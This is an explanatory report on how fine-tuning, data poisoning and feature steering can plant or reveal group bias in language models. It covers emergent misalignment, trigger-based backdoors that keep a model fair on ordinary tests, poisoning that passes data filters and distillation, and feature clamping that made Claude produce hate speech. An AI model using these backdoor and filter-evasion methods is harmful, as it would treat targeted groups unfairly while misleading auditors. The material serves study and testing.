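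In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues trained four open models on 1,000 questions and answers from animal breeding and similar fields. Unlike the slanted economics answers, these had nothing wrong with them. Farmers routinely choose animals by sex, and a model that helps them do so is behaving properly. The researchers then asked the models 1,000 questions about gender equality among people, including fairness at work, and a judge model classified which answers were misaligned.

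| Model | Misaligned answers on gender equality, before | After | Misaligned answers on a standard general test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 1.8% |

The last column uses the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment rely on, and all four models look nearly harmless on them. The damage missed most subjects but clearly affected one that the training data did not cover, which a builder would not expect.

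Bakman and colleagues call this *context confusion* and explain it in terms of the model's activations. In the original model, questions about selecting staff and selecting livestock have similar activations, perhaps because they have a similar structure. Fine-tuning shifts the activations for both in much the same direction, so the behaviour learned for livestock questions also appears in answers to staff questions.

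The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers designed the test questions as counterparts to the training questions, with similar wording, and then made them harder. They checked the influence of wording on a parallel task, in which models learned to share research data and then gave bad advice about private user data. Thorough rewording lowered the misalignment without removing it. They also found context confusion with Dolly, a public instruction dataset they did not write, so the effect does not depend entirely on their own examples. The gender score counts misaligned answers but does not record which sex they favoured.

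The usual remedy, mixing general safety examples into the training data, did not work reliably. On the privacy task, misalignment stayed high even with four times as many safety examples as task examples. Examples of good answers about user privacy did remove it. To apply that remedy to a group bias, a builder would need to know which group to protect, and could not tell from a training file about cattle that the group was women applying for jobs.

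### When the training was meant to reduce bias

Well-meant training can also have side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to give less gender-biased answers, using thousands of pairs of preferred and rejected answers to BBQ questions. Overall results improved for most kinds of group, but the average hid declines on questions whose right answer is "unknown". On those questions, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability. This means the models more often named somebody when they should have abstained, which is not quite the same as consistently siding against one group.

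Something similar seems to happen with nationality when developers adapt a model to a region. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with regional models fine-tuned from it, using questions about contested Russian claims. All the regional models drifted substantially from Gemma. One was Lapa, a Ukrainian model whose extra training was presumably on literature, culture and everyday language. Its answers were further from the factual position in Ukrainian than in English, and furthest in Russian. A Ukrainian developer is very unlikely to have wanted this, and the researchers suggest thin Russian-language coverage in the training data as one cause. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also traces models' preferences among countries to *post-training*, the stage in which a developer shapes a model after it has learned from web text, and finds that these preferences change with the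 language of the question.

### How dependable is the effect?

It varies a great deal from one model to another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, discrimination among them. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

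Here *r* is the rate of the behaviour before training and *r′* is the rate after. If a model discriminated in 10% of its answers before training, a shift of 0.18 would raise that rate to about 26%.

Averaged over the datasets, the shift in discrimination was 0.698 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.333 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.207 for Gemma-3-12B (the model in the mortgage study) and practically zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for some of its shift. The discrimination score compares answers with a reference answer, so a model that has merely become worse at reading can look more prejudiced. Qwen3.8 may have shifted so little because it was hard to train this way, rather than because it is especially fair. It has an unusual design, in which the low-rank corrections could not reach part of most layers. The researchers trained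 each combination only once, so every figure is subject to chance variation between runs.

In the same experiment, the result depended heavily on the measure. The models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the standard eight questions, so the original finding did not reappear on that test. Someone who ran only that test would have reported the dataset as safe, but the models' discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

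Other studies found that details of the data matter more than one would expect if fine-tuning changed the model's character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of several datasets and changed only the format, turning medical advice into code or insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate recovery that a misaligned model seemed to make after a few good examples. With lengths matched, the models could be pushed into and out of misalignment repeatedly. That result is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment from insecure code.

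In the economics experiment, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the shifts unevenly. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten areas tested, while the right-leaning copy differed significantly in only two. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-12B, the shifts were smaller (−0.04 and +0.09).

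Fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers in ways that don't match the political associations of the training data. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both copies changed their answers on immigration enforcement, abortion and gay marriage in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Each occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9. When asked to explain such answers, the copies sometimes defended them, sometimes gave a different number as the one intended, and sometimes produced nonsense. Training used fewer than 100 examples, all blunt statements of preference, so the copies may have learned only to express opinions,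 or lost some of their coherence. An occasional rating of 1 is therefore not enough to show that someone deliberately trained a model to be hostile to gay people.

### Where a tester should look

The training data is a poor guide to where the bias will turn up. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) aims to build datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data to one set of judge models but whose effects a set of auditor models fails to predict. The most important comparison is therefore between the model before and after fine-tuning, on questions about many groups and subjects. A second comparison, with a copy trained on the same questions but with unobjectionable answers, separates the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Domingues and colleagues had such copies for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no misalignment in the copies.

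Li and colleagues found that the closer a question lies to the average of the training questions in the original model's activations, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. This fits Bakman and colleagues' explanation of context confusion, where the questions about people lay close to the questions about animals. Testers can't cover every subject, but with access to the activations they could rank a large pool of questions about nationality, religion and race by distance from the training data and start with the nearest. However, Li and colleagues measured malice in general, and the correlation may not be as strong for bias against a particular group.

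How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattery or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. The behaviour tended to spread to other prompts when the training prompt kept the model close to its default character, and tended not to when the prompt gave it a distant one. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. Moving a prompt's activations closer to the default before training also made the behaviour spread more widely, so the link is probably not a coincidence. A test that leaves out the system prompt might therefore miss a group bias that a company trained in under its own unusual prompt.

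Researchers disagree about whether a change of "character" explains how narrow fine-tuning spreads. Li and colleagues gave models an evil persona through a prompt and found no relation between distance and malice, unlike in the fine-tuned models, so they reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character. They also found that the internal direction for misalignment differs between datasets. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model worse. This is a reason not to rely on a single internal signal for detection, such as the toxic persona feature, although that feature distinguished misaligned from aligned models in every case Wang and colleagues examined.

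Builders have some control over the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models misbehaved on the topic they were trained on (p_in) and on another topic (p_out). After a standard transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the two fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour carries over. Changing the length or rate of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the more thoroughly it learned the behaviour, the further the behaviour spread. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for flattery, which spread to new topics about as strongly as it took hold on the old one. Nobody has yet established which of the two group bias resembles. The answer matters for one-layer corrections like Tripathy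 and Buckmann's. If someone trained a bias about mortgages into a late layer, it might stay mostly within mortgages if it behaves like unsafe advice, but it would also show up in job applications if it behaves like flattery.

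## Can someone who supplies only training data plant a bias for or against a group?

In the fine-tuning experiments so far, the same people chose the data and ran the training. An outside supplier, such as a contractor who writes example answers, controls neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Researchers have nevertheless planted group bias through training data alone in text classifiers, which only sort text into categories. The evidence for chat models is less direct, because most of it concerns topics, products or favourite countries, and hardly any concerns decisions about people.

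### How examples tie an attitude to a topic

If every training example about a certain politician contains a disparaging remark, and the examples about everything else are ordinary, the model can fit the data by learning to disparage that politician, even if nobody states the rule. A few examples can be enough, probably because the model can already identify the politician and write insults, and only has to learn when to use them.

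It is hard to predict how far a model will generalise from so few examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned examples to make models insert certain kinds of content into their answers. When the content was years, the examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average. When it was people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Similarly, a model taught to praise a few Danish companies might praise only those companies, or Danish companies in general.

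If a trigger is made of specific words, the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and found that similar-looking phrases seldom worked. A tester is very unlikely to find such a phrase by chance. If a trigger is instead defined by meaning, anyone who asks about the chosen subject will set it off, whatever words they use. When that subject is the targeted group, an ordinary comparison between that group and another should reveal the bias.

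### Equal treatment until the trigger appears

An attacker who wants the model to pass such a comparison has to make the bias depend on both the group and a separate trigger. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, define this aim through the gap in accuracy between two groups:

Φ(D) = |Acc(D_b) − Acc(D_a)|

Here D_a contains the test cases from the targeted group, D_b contains those from the other group, and Acc is the share of cases the model gets right. The attacker wants Φ(D) ≈ 0 on ordinary cases and Φ(τ(D)) ≫ 0 when τ adds the trigger to every case. In the loan example, Danish and Peruvian applicants would receive equally accurate decisions until a certain phrase appeared in their files.

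Equal accuracy can hide disparate treatment, just as equal approval rates can. If the triggered model wrongly approved one in ten Danes and wrongly rejected one in ten Peruvians, Φ would be zero.

Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, planted this kind of bias in text classifiers by changing only the training data. One of their tasks was to detect toxic comments, with Jewish and Muslim topics as the groups. They first found that an ordinary trigger caused errors about equally for every group, with an accuracy gap below 0.2 percentage points in one test. To create a gap, they had to include examples showing that the trigger made no difference for the other group. On average, the resulting classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer for over 85% of the targeted group's texts that contained the trigger, and they stayed accurate and fair on text without it. A social network using one of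 these classifiers could let through toxic comments about Jews that contained the trigger, while still catching those about Muslims.

This is direct evidence that a data supplier can plant a hidden group bias. But a classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and the person who writes the training examples also assigns their labels. A chat model has already had far more training, including training to avoid insulting people, before it is trained on the poisoned examples.

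### Turning a chat model against a topic

Das and colleagues treat the model builder as the attacker. They used five methods to make Llama-2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, speak well or badly of Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations and had a newer model score the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original Llama-2 scored 0.13 on each topic. Training for negativity raised the average score to between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the method. Training for positivity barely lowered it, to 0.10 at best.

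Most of the biased models kept their general knowledge, scoring within 0.05 of the original model's 0.46 on a standard multiple-choice test. But training badly damaged the most negative model, which scored 0.61 for negativity about Biden and only 0.21 on the knowledge test, where guessing among the four options would give about 0.25. A model produced by another method is more worrying because it reached 0.53 for negativity about Biden with no loss of knowledge.

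A builder can poison as much of the data as it likes, and the poisoned share in these experiments ranged from 5% to 100%. The 5% runs are the closest to what an outsider could manage. In those runs, the most effective method scored between 0.25 and 0.53, and larger shares gave it no clear advantage.

That method used answers from GPT-4, while the others used Llama-2's own. Triggers defined by meaning produced more negativity on average than triggers made of specific words, but much of the difference came from the GPT-4 answers. Plain fine-tuning with a meaning-based trigger produced an average negativity of 0.21, about the same as the word-based methods.

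The measure may partly explain the failure to plant positive bias. Das and colleagues point out that Llama-2 was already positive about the three topics, and that it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which makes the positive answers harder to learn. But their scale also gives both neutral and enthusiastic answers a score near 0, so a model's score would barely change if its answers went from polite to enthusiastic. Even if favouritism is hard to plant, that offers little protection, because an attacker can produce the same gap between Danes and Peruvians by making the model treat Peruvians worse.

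The researchers also tried two ways of removing the bias. The first retrains the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. This substantially lowered knowledge scores, often left the strongest negative bias in place, and made some models that had been trained to be positive more negative than the original model. The second compares the suspect model's next word with a trusted model's choice and uses the trusted model's word when the two differ suspiciously. This removed most of the bias with little loss of quality, but it requires running two models at once. The trusted model here was the unaltered original, which a company that had downloaded only the biased copy might not have.

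None of the three targets is a nationality, religion or race, so applying these results to Peruvians is an inference. Developers probably train chat models more thoroughly to avoid insulting ethnic groups than to be kind to politicians, so planting a bias against a nationality might take more examples. The experiments also measured tone, not decisions. Llama-2 is an old model, and the researchers' assumption that newer designs would respond the same way needs to be tested.

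### A dialect as the trigger

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* tests something closer to a bias against people. The researchers paired questions written in African American English with answers expressing racist stereotypes, and mixed these pairs into a public set of ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned two small Llama-3.2 models on the mixture, then asked both models questions in African American English and Standard American English. Because a dialect runs through a whole sentence, it can signal a group without naming it, and a search of the training data for unusual words would not find it.

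The table gives the toxicity of the answers, as scored by an automatic classifier, for some of the mixtures.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Smaller model: African American English | Smaller model: Standard English | Larger model: African American English | Larger model: Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
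| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Some of the gaps between dialects are very large, but they follow no regular pattern. With 200 poisoned examples, raising the number of ordinary examples from 4,000 to 15,000 nearly tripled the smaller model's toxicity on African American English and cut the larger model's by more than 90%. The larger model also treated the dialects differently before poisoning. The researchers give one figure for each condition, without a margin of error, and chance differences between training runs could account for much of the irregularity.

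They also asked GPT-4o to look for ten stereotypes in the answers, and it found them even where the toxicity score was low. This suggests that toxicity scores can miss stereotypes, but it is weak evidence about poisoning. For a small Qwen model, GPT-4o flagged 34% of answers after training with four poisoned examples and 42% after training with 200, so most of what it flagged probably had another cause. They showed it only answers to prompts in African American English, so the results don't compare groups.

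The poisoned models produced racial slurs when asked for offensive content, although the poisoned examples contained no such slurs and the unpoisoned models had refused. The training therefore seems to have weakened the models' safeguards in general, as narrow fine-tuning on other bad answers can. The researchers could have tested how far the dialect itself had become a trigger by training another copy on the same racist answers to questions in Standard English. If that copy had shown the same gap between dialects, the gap would not have depended on the dialect of the poisoned questions.

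### Passing a bias on, and getting it past the filters

Companies often train a small, cheap model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called *distillation*. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted bias passes from teacher to student. They put 25 poisoned examples among the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher. The teacher then inserted adverts for an invented company into 69.4% of its product-review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9% of its own. Neither model inserted adverts in other tasks.

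The difference between those two figures is within the variation across three training runs, but the students also exceeded their teachers in three other pairings of models. The company that trains the student never handles the original 25 examples, but it does handle the teacher's biased answers and could notice the adverts in them.

The biases in these experiments were adverts, phishing links, insecure code, unprompted suggestions of meat dishes and a habit of setting children's poems in the United States. The poems are the closest to a national bias. Their titles gave no location, but the teacher set 76% of them in the United States and the student set 89% there. The researchers could not test political propaganda because of their organisation's rules.

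Several filters failed to pick out the poisoned examples. One flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the poisoned answers were more predictable than the ordinary ones. A toxicity detector found nothing, and a model that rated each example for bias scored the poisoned ones much the same as clean text. Most of these tools detect hostility, and an advert contains none, so they might well do better with insults aimed at Peruvians than with a courteous rejection letter that gives the applicant's debts as the reason.

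*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several developers acquired a preference for the United Kingdom or Catholicism from training data that looked harmless. Filtering the data did not reliably prevent this, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack. Questioning the trained model directly raised suspicion every time for a simple version of the attack, but it also did so in 30% of checks on an unpoisoned model. Questioning worked much less well when a trigger controlled the preference.

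The researchers measured preference by asking the models to name their favourites, so this is also evidence about attitudes rather than decisions on applicants. But it suggests that a positive attitude is easier to plant than you would expect from the scores for Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Large datasets offer some protection if an attacker must supply a certain share of the training data, because the attacker would have to contribute more as the dataset grows. If a fixed number of examples is enough, the same small contribution could affect a model of any size.

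Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their data. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

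Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples and found that datasets with the same poisoned share had about the same effect, even when one contained twice as many poisoned examples as the other.

A simpler kind of model shows why the share might matter. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, poisoned ordinary classifiers to make them less fair to a protected group, often with little cost in accuracy. Part of their analysis concerns naive Bayes classifiers, which work from frequencies in the training data. One such frequency is the proportion of refused applicants who belong to the group:

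(r + k) / (R + k)

Here R is the number of refusals in the clean data, r is the number of those that concern the group, and k is the number of refusals of group members that the attacker adds. With R = 1,000, r = 100 and k = 100, the group's share of refusals rises from 10% to about 18%. With ten times as much clean data and the same k, it rises only to about 11%. Clean examples may counteract an untriggered preference in a language model in a similar way, although language models do not simply count.

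When poisoned examples contain a trigger, adding clean data can even strengthen their effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) revisited an experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. They paired the outdated names with requests from a user called Michael. A Qwen model trained on 600 of these examples showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with bird names still in use today, the figure rose to 71.9%, while the persona rarely appeared in answers to other users. In tests with a fixed amount of data, the effect was strongest when an intermediate share of the examples was poisoned and almost disappeared when all or none were.

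They explain this with a small regression model. Suppose the strength of the planted trait in an answer is roughly

*w*₁ × task + *w*₂ × trigger

where "task" is 1 for a request about birds and 0 otherwise, and "trigger" is 1 if Michael is asking. In the poisoned examples both are always 1, so the data determine only the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂. Training tends to credit the task, which leaves *w*₂ small, and Michael sees nothing odd when he asks about something else. The clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait. They push *w*₁ towards zero, and *w*₂ has to make up the difference.

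This may also reconcile the conflicting results. In the fine-tuning experiment where only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the data always included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, for every poisoned request with the trigger. The model could already learn the trigger from that contrast, so further ordinary examples added little. Draganov and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples for a preference that had no trigger, so clean examples could only dilute it. This explanation is untested for group bias, and the dialect results do not settle it, because extra clean data had opposite effects on two models.

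How the attacker writes the examples also matters. In *PoisonForge*, every attack used ten poisoned examples, but the success rate on one task, averaged over 12 models, ranged from 21% to 58% depending on how the examples were designed. The number or share of poisoned examples is not enough to predict how strong a bias will be.

This makes it risky for a builder to judge a supplier's file by training a test model on that file alone. The bias may appear only after the builder mixes the file with its own data. The share of poisoned examples in the whole dataset can also understate the risk when the targeted group is rarely mentioned. If 50 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and all 50 mention Peruvians, the share is only 0.05%, but if just 100 examples in the dataset mention Peruvians, half of those come from the attacker.

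### Does later training remove the bias?

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned from a supplier's data, and this can weaken what the supplier planted. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger for switching from English to German gradually lost its effect as a model was trained further on clean text.

Luo and Shu observed a similar decline in a group bias. They adapted the BadFair method to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, with women as the targeted group. At first, the trigger opened a gap of about 56 percentage points between the model's accuracy for men and for women. After two further rounds of training on other parts of the body, the gap had shrunk to 6 to 7 points. Their own method kept the gap at 28 to 33 points, but it requires control of the original training, which a data supplier does not have.

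The decline may be slower in a chat model, and a gap of 6 points would still matter to the women affected. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the safety training that a commercial model normally receives, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

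## What happens when features linked to a group are turned up or down?

Someone who controls the software that runs a model can also change a single feature while the model is running, without further training. Researchers have done this mainly to understand models or make them fairer, but their experiments show how much bias one feature can produce. The experiments are also relevant to testing, because a tester might hope to find bias by searching for features with suspicious labels.

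### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The *encoder* takes a model's activations x at one point in a text and computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by that feature's activity:

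x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the autoencoder to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features at zero. It doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. The features are labelled afterwards, usually by another language model, which writes a short description of each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

To *clamp* a feature is to hold it at a chosen value *c*, whatever the text. The software sets aside the part of x that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, puts *c* in place of fᵢ(x), and adds the missing part back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

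x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

This is activation steering along the feature's direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that b₀ is zero, and that a Peruvian's loan application produces x = (2, 1.2). The autoencoder has three features:

| Feature | wᵢ | bᵢ | Activity | Direction dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (1, 0) |
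| Peru | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Football | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 (the sum is −0.88) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The decoder rebuilds 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which misses x by (0, 0.2). With that error added back, clamping the Peru feature at 6 gives (2, 6.2), and clamping it at 0 gives (2, 0.2). The remaining 0.2 is in the Peru direction, so switching a feature off may not remove all the information about its concept.

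### Hatred and prejudice in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early autoencoders worked on very small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released that March. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Some features responded to famous people, cities or programming errors. Others responded to text linking Muslims with terrorism, to racist claims about crime, or to slurs against ethnic groups.

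The researchers clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs at 20 times the highest activity it had reached on ordinary text, well outside their usual range of −10 to 10 times that maximum. Claude then alternated between racist tirades and attacks on itself as a "deplorable bot". The researchers warned that the result did not mean Claude would write such things in normal use. The experiment shows that strongly activating this feature could make Claude produce hate speech, but not that Claude treated any group worse before the intervention.

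In a milder example, the researchers turned up a feature that responded to discussions of gender imbalance in professions. When they asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse, it called the nurse "she" and remarked that women had historically dominated the profession. The answer both follows a stereotype and comments on it, so a tester could score it as more biased or as more aware of bias.

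Even 34 million features did not cover everything Claude had learned. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have a feature. A small nationality might therefore have no feature even if the model has learned a good deal about it. Tripathy and Buckmann, who failed to find a racial feature, used autoencoders about two thousand times smaller.

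### Twenty-nine features and eleven kinds of bias

The first experiments relied on striking examples. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) added measurements on the same model. The researchers varied the strength of 29 features from −20 to 20. These included features for Asian ethnicity, hatred of ethnic and religious groups, and the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. For all 29, Claude's scores on two tests of general and medical knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

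The researchers measured eleven kinds of bias. Nine, including nationality, race and religion, came from BBQ, and the other two came from multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Some features had the effect their labels suggest. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising the left-wing feature reduced the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost zero.

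Other effects were *off-target*, meaning that a feature for one subject changed answers about another. The feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9. Someone who tested only the second feature, which is the more obvious choice, would have concluded that Claude could hardly be turned against immigrants.

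Off-target effects may come from the model's own associations rather than a defect in steering. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) describes a test that used prompts instead of features to change Claude's opinions. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time after a prompt describing moderate opposition to abortion, and 16% of the time after one describing moderate support for abortion rights, though neither prompt mentioned immigration. The rate did not fall steadily as support rose, since a prompt describing *strong* support for abortion rights gave 41%, but the results suggest that prompts can affect answers on other subjects about as much as features do.

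Most encouragingly, turning up either of two features, labelled "neutrality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without changing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. As with the steering methods that Li, Song and colleagues examined, it may have lowered the bias score only because the model named people less often. The loss of accuracy fits this explanation but does not prove it.

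Whether a result is neutral also depends on how the test defines neutrality. Turning up a separate feature for *political* neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split on a two-sided question. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. A company that turned this feature up to make its model fairer to immigrants could instead get more answers hostile to them.

### A racial feature in hospital notes

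None of these tests involved a decision about a person. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, came closer. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the features active in two Gemma-2 models as they processed hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African American", but also to imprisonment, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of cocaine.

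The researchers then gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the feature linked to Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature linked to white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to state each patient's race, and they usually gave the race linked to the feature that was turned up, so the feature linked to white patients did affect the models' answers, though it had little effect on predicted belligerence.

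The large increases probably exaggerate how much a patient's race affects the model's answers in ordinary use. The researchers used 100 other summaries to choose the steering strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to a measure of garbled text, which favours strengths that produce the effect. The feature also covers more than race. If it responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, turning it up may indicate to the model both that the patient is Black and that the patient has a violent history. One can regard this mixture as the prejudice itself, because the model stores the two ideas together. But to find out how the model treats real Black patients, a tester would still have to change only the stated race in the notes.

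None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the model instead cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The rejection letter in the loan example would be just as uninformative.

Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. Asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model made the patient Black in 88% of cases. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, in which the models had to draw conclusions from a patient's notes, Ahsan and Wallace found no reliable reduction in bias. One would expect this if the model has other ways of representing race, or if the autoencoder leaves out some of the information, as with the 0.2 in the example above.

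### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude because its weights are not public. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness and for making lists also worked as labelled.

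Many other features did not match their labels. One in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A tester who turned up that feature to look for bias against Moroccans could instead be measuring the effect of those letters.

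Features with the same label sometimes had different effects too. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and steered the model differently. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Ahsan and Wallace had found a related problem in hospital notes, where a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements. The public label came from general web text, which mentions replacing car parts more often than replacing heart valves.

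Steering could also be erratic. At strength 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. This example is weak evidence because each setting produced a single short text and the software chose words partly at random, so almost any small disturbance might have replaced baseball with another sport. Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand and do not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to rule out relying on the method where safety is at stake. That is reasonable, but it does not mean features are useless for research.

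They also object to Anthropic's safe range of −5 to 5. Steering a feature that has no effect would leave a model's knowledge intact, so the range shows only that steering did no damage, not that it worked. The objection is fair for features that had little effect, but not for the anti-abortion feature, which changed half of the answers about abortion within that range.

### Choosing features by what they do

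If labels are unreliable, a researcher can choose features by their effect on the model's output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a reason to do so. For two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they switched off each feature. This change had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the feature's activity, but about 0.81 with an estimate based on how strongly the output depended on the feature.

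Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this idea into a quick test. Some features, which they call *input features*, mainly detect words in the text. *Output features* mainly influence what the model writes next. To tell them apart, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours, turn the feature up on a neutral opening such as "In my experience," and look at whichever listed token the model now ranks highest:

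P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The feature's *output score* is P with steering minus P without it. For example, if turning up a Peru feature raises the probability of "Peru" from near zero to 0.4 and makes it the most likely next word, the score is about 0.4.

Few features scored highly both at detecting something in the input and at influencing the output. Those that detected input were mostly in the early layers, and those that influenced output were mostly in the later ones. One early feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up to high strength made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just come before, but did not make it write about anything primary.

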